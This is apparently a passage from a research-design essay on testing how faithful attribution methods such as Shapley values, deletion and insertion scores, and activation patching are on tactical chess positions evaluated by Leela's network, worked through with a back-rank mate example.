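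A legal board can still be unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues used Deep-kNN to measure how familiar an altered input is to a network. The method compares the network's internal activations on that input with its activations on real data, and they used the distance to the single nearest example. In chess, the real data could be positions from games, and the activations could be the 2,048 numbers that Leela's value head takes as input. The researcher could then accept altered boards that are no farther from their nearest neighbor than 95% of new game positions are.

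Excluding unfamiliar boards may favour replacements that remove less information. Picard and colleagues found this trade-off with images, and tried instead an image optimised to produce no activity in the network's penultimate layer. Such an image has no equivalent on a chessboard, but a chess researcher can report results at several cut-offs for excluding boards.

### The back-rank pair with a known answer

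To show that it can detect a difference, the experiment should also include a value function whose workings are known. A short program is enough. For example, it could give White a winning chance of 0.95 if White's rook is on e1 and Black's pawns are on f7, g7 and h7. Otherwise, it would count material (100 for a pawn, 500 for a rook and 900 for a queen) and convert the balance to a winning chance with Spinnato's formula.

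With the pawn on h7, the program's value for White is 0.95. With the pawn on h6, only material counts, and Black's chance is 0.81. On the h7 board, one ranking starts with the four pieces that the mate requires, followed by White's pawns and Black's queen. The other uses textbook values, so the rook comes first, then White's pawns, Black's pawns and Black's queen. The table gives the exact scores, measured for the side that is ahead.

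| Board | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn on h7 | Necessary pieces first | 0.142 | 0.869 |
| Pawn on h7 | Textbook values | 0.111 | 0.894 |
| Pawn on h7 | Average of all rankings | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Pawn on h6 | Textbook values | 0.165 | 0.936 |
| Pawn on h6 | Average of all rankings | 0.616 | 0.616 |

On the h7 board, the textbook ranking does better on both tests. Its deletion score is the lowest of any ranking, so its rescaled score is 1. Yet Black's three pawns are ranked as harmful to White, even though removing any one of them lowers White's chance from 0.95 to 0.25.

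This happens because both rankings remove the rook first, which ends the mate. On all the later boards, White's pawns help White and Black's pawns help Black, as in the textbook. In the insertion test, the rook alone raises White's chance to 0.86, and adding Black's pawns lowers it until the third one completes the mating pattern. The tests therefore spend most of their steps on boards without a mate.

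The comparison between boards is misleading too. The textbook ranking is exactly right on the h6 board, but its deletion score there (0.165) is worse than on the h7 board (0.111). An average over many such pairs could suggest that attributions are more faithful in tactical positions.

The program is deliberately simple, and a trained network may respond more gradually when pieces are removed. Still, the example proves that a misleading ranking can get the best possible deletion score even when every altered board is legal and the value function handles each one as designed. If the full experiment failed to detect this case, finding no difference in Leela would be weak evidence that there is none.

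### Removing groups of pieces

A test can stay close to the real position by removing small groups of pieces from the full board. The back-rank position has 162 groups of one to four pieces. For each group, the researcher can compare the actual change in value with the change the attribution predicts. This would immediately show that the textbook attribution is unfaithful, since it predicts that White gains when Black loses a pawn.

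For two pieces i and j, the interaction is

I(i, j) = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

The interaction is +g if both pieces are necessary for a gain g, −g if either piece alone is enough, and zero if their effects are additive. So the measure distinguishes joint dependence from either-or dependence, which removing one piece at a time can't do.

Saturation can look like an interaction, as in the quiet position where White is a rook and a pawn ahead. The same conversion formula gives White a chance of 0.901 with both extra pieces, 0.591 without the rook, 0.863 without the pawn and 0.500 without either. The interaction is −0.053 in probability but zero in log odds.

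The Faithful Shapley Interaction extends Shapley values to groups of features up to a chosen size, scoring them so that the sum of the scores approximates the model's output as closely as possible. Calculating it directly needs every combination of features, and *TT-FSI* (2026) proposes a faster method. For the back-rank mate, the groups would need to include up to four pieces, because pairs and triples can't fully describe a condition that requires all four. On a board with 14 removable pieces, that means 1,470 scores instead of 14, a list that may be faithful but that few people could read.

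A shorter explanation would list only the groups that end the tactic and contain no smaller group that does, but it should list all of them. If White has rooks on d1 and e1, there are four such groups: each of Black's three pawns alone, and the two rooks together. Møller and colleagues also used a test that looks for the smallest alteration that changes a classifier's answer. In this chess example, looking only for the single smallest group would miss the rooks.

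### Moving pieces and scoring squares

Removing White's rook takes away both the mate and five pawns' worth of material, while moving it from e1 to f1 takes away only the mate. In the program described above, White's chance falls to 0.19 when the rook is moved and to 0.04 when it is removed. The drop to 0.19 measures what the rook contributes to the tactic, and the further drop to 0.04 measures its remaining material value.

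Replacing a piece can also show why it matters. If a black bishop stood on h7 instead of the pawn, the king would still be trapped and White would still have mate. A black knight there could block the check on f8. The pawn matters because it occupies the king's escape square, and a test that only removes the pawn can't distinguish this role from its others.

Empty squares should be features too. To test one, the researcher can place several different pieces on it and report the range of changes as well as the average, since the average can hide differences between pieces. Pawns alone aren't enough, because they can't stand on the first or last rank, and the key square in the back-rank mate is e8. A white knight on e8 blocks the rook, but a black knight there changes nothing, since White captures it with mate.

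Squares need a separate analysis because an attribution that only separates occupied squares from empty ones could look fairly accurate on a full board. Comparing the pieces only with one another would remove that advantage. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar effect in attributions for features inside a network, where part of one version's advantage disappeared once the comparison controlled for which features were active.

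### Stricter removal tests

Deletion and insertion scores should remain separate, because they can disagree sharply. On one network in Zhang and McMillan's comparison of 16 standard and optimised methods, integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.039) but the worst insertion score (0.098). The attributions they optimised for insertion had the best insertion score (0.729) and the worst deletion score (0.185).

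Neither score takes the size of the contributions into account. A test by Huang and Chan does, by keeping each feature with a probability that depends on its attribution s. To make sure that every method keeps the same share of the input on average, they raise the scores to a power α, chosen so that

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

where π is the required share and m is the number of features. Suppose an attribution gives two pieces 0.81 and 0.25, so that it would keep 53% of them on average. If π is 0.70, α is ½, and the new probabilities are 0.90 and 0.50. In chess, the researcher would sample many boards this way and average the results.

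Huang and Chan also run the test in two ways, either recomputing attention for each altered text or keeping the attention pattern from the original. With fixed attention, the output changes mainly because of the information that the altered words carried. Leela's networks also use attention, so the same comparison is possible for them. When removing a defender creates a mate, recomputing attention may let the network respond to a tactic that isn't in the real position. Fixing attention might reduce that effect, but it also puts the network in a state that normal play wouldn't produce.

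The popular check of whether a method's contributions add up to the output should not count as evidence of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some methods pass it by construction. Shapley values are one such method, so they would pass on every tactical position, including the ones they explain badly.

### Comparing the order of the methods

The researcher would apply the same explanation methods, such as single-piece removal, Shapley values, LIME and several gradient methods, to all the positions. The researcher would then rank the methods by average faithfulness score separately in each of the four cells defined by the search gap and the patching result. Forgotten puzzles would form their own group.

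Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

r = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / [n · (n² − 1)]

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. With six methods, swapping two neighbors gives r = 0.94, while swapping the best and the worst gives −0.43. Some disagreement will come from chance, so the researcher should first split the quiet positions in half at random many times and compare the halves. The order has changed only if quiet and tactical positions agree clearly less than two halves of the quiet group do.

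The tactical group should also be divided by whether the reply lands on the first move's square and whether the line ends in mate, because Cruz found different internal effects in these cases. He analyzed only types with more than 50 puzzles, and this design has many more divisions, so it needs a large starting set.

Six methods, two scores and four cells give 48 results, about two of which would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, most associations between attributions and measured effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

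### Checking the scores against patching

If patching shows that the value depends on the squares of future moves, a good attribution should also find the pieces involved in the line. Zhang and colleagues measure such agreement with

precision = Σ |aᵢ · gᵢ| / Σ |aᵢ|

recall = Σ |aᵢ · gᵢ| / Σ |gᵢ|

where aᵢ is the attribution, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gᵢ is 1 for a relevant feature and 0 for any other. They also compute both measures for positive contributions alone. On the h7 board, all four necessary pieces support White's win, but the textbook attribution gives a positive number only to the rook. Its recall for positive contributions is therefore just 0.14, despite its perfect deletion score.

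The list of relevant pieces should come from the rules or from a search, as with checkmate, not from the attributions. If either of two pieces is enough, the list should include both.

Another check adapts the ratio ρ, which measures how much of an insertion score survives when a researcher switches off the components behind the original output. Zhang and McMillan set those components to zero and say that nobody has tried activation patching instead. Matched pairs make patching possible. During the insertion test, the researcher builds up the tactical board and its quiet twin in the same order. At each step, the researcher replaces the activations on the tactical board's future-move squares with those from the quiet board. The two boards are identical until the piece that differs between them is added, so patching has no effect before then, and any earlier rise in value can't depend on the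 difference between the boards.

The control is to patch the same number of nearby squares that play no part in the line. In the original work, switching off random channels left about 99.5% of the insertion score, while switching off the important ones left 36% to 46% for most methods. The results were less clear on an image transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels. The optimised attributions kept 45% of their score, and two ordinary methods kept 46% and 47%. Leela's network is also a transformer, so this ratio may not separate good attributions from bad ones.

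### What the possible results would mean

If tactical positions have worse scores but the methods stay in the same order, researchers could choose a method on ordinary positions and use it on tactical ones, but they should trust its individual attributions less there. The main alternative explanation for the worse scores is saturation of the network's value near 0 or 1. The difference came from the scale if it disappears when the positions compared have equal starting values away from 0 and 1. If it remains after the scores are rescaled against random rankings, the attributions are probably less faithful on tactical positions.

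A change in the order of the methods would be more serious, because a method chosen on quiet positions could be a poor choice for tactical ones. Single-piece removal might be such a method, since it gives no credit to interchangeable attackers. Unfamiliar boards could also change the order, because it can depend on how the test removes features. Picard and colleagues found that an earlier measure designed to prevent this dependence did not fully succeed. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison on familiar boards only, and again with pieces moved instead of removed. If the new order persists in both comparisons, unfamiliar boards are an unlikely cause.

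The scores could also stay high while the attributions miss pieces on the winning line, as they do in the back-rank example. In that case the tests would be failing. Before concluding this, the researcher has to show by patching that the network's value depends on the line, since a faithful attribution should leave out pieces the network ignores.

Puzzle selection could produce the same pattern, because Jenner and colleagues' filter favors sacrifices. The sacrificed piece is often valuable, so a ranking based on material may put it near the top. That is enough for an excellent deletion score under the joint rule. Separate results for puzzles without a shared square would show whether the problem is limited to sacrifices.

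If quiet and tactical positions give the same results, the tests may work equally well on both. Another possible explanation is that the network is counting pieces in both groups. The patching result and the network's own search gap would help reveal this. The program with the known answer shows whether the experiment could have detected a difference, and a confidence interval shows how large a difference it could have missed.

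Selection is a particular concern for this last result because requiring a single edit tends to exclude positions with interchangeable pieces. The researcher could include them by allowing two edits, such as moving both rooks, and checking that neither edit is enough alone.
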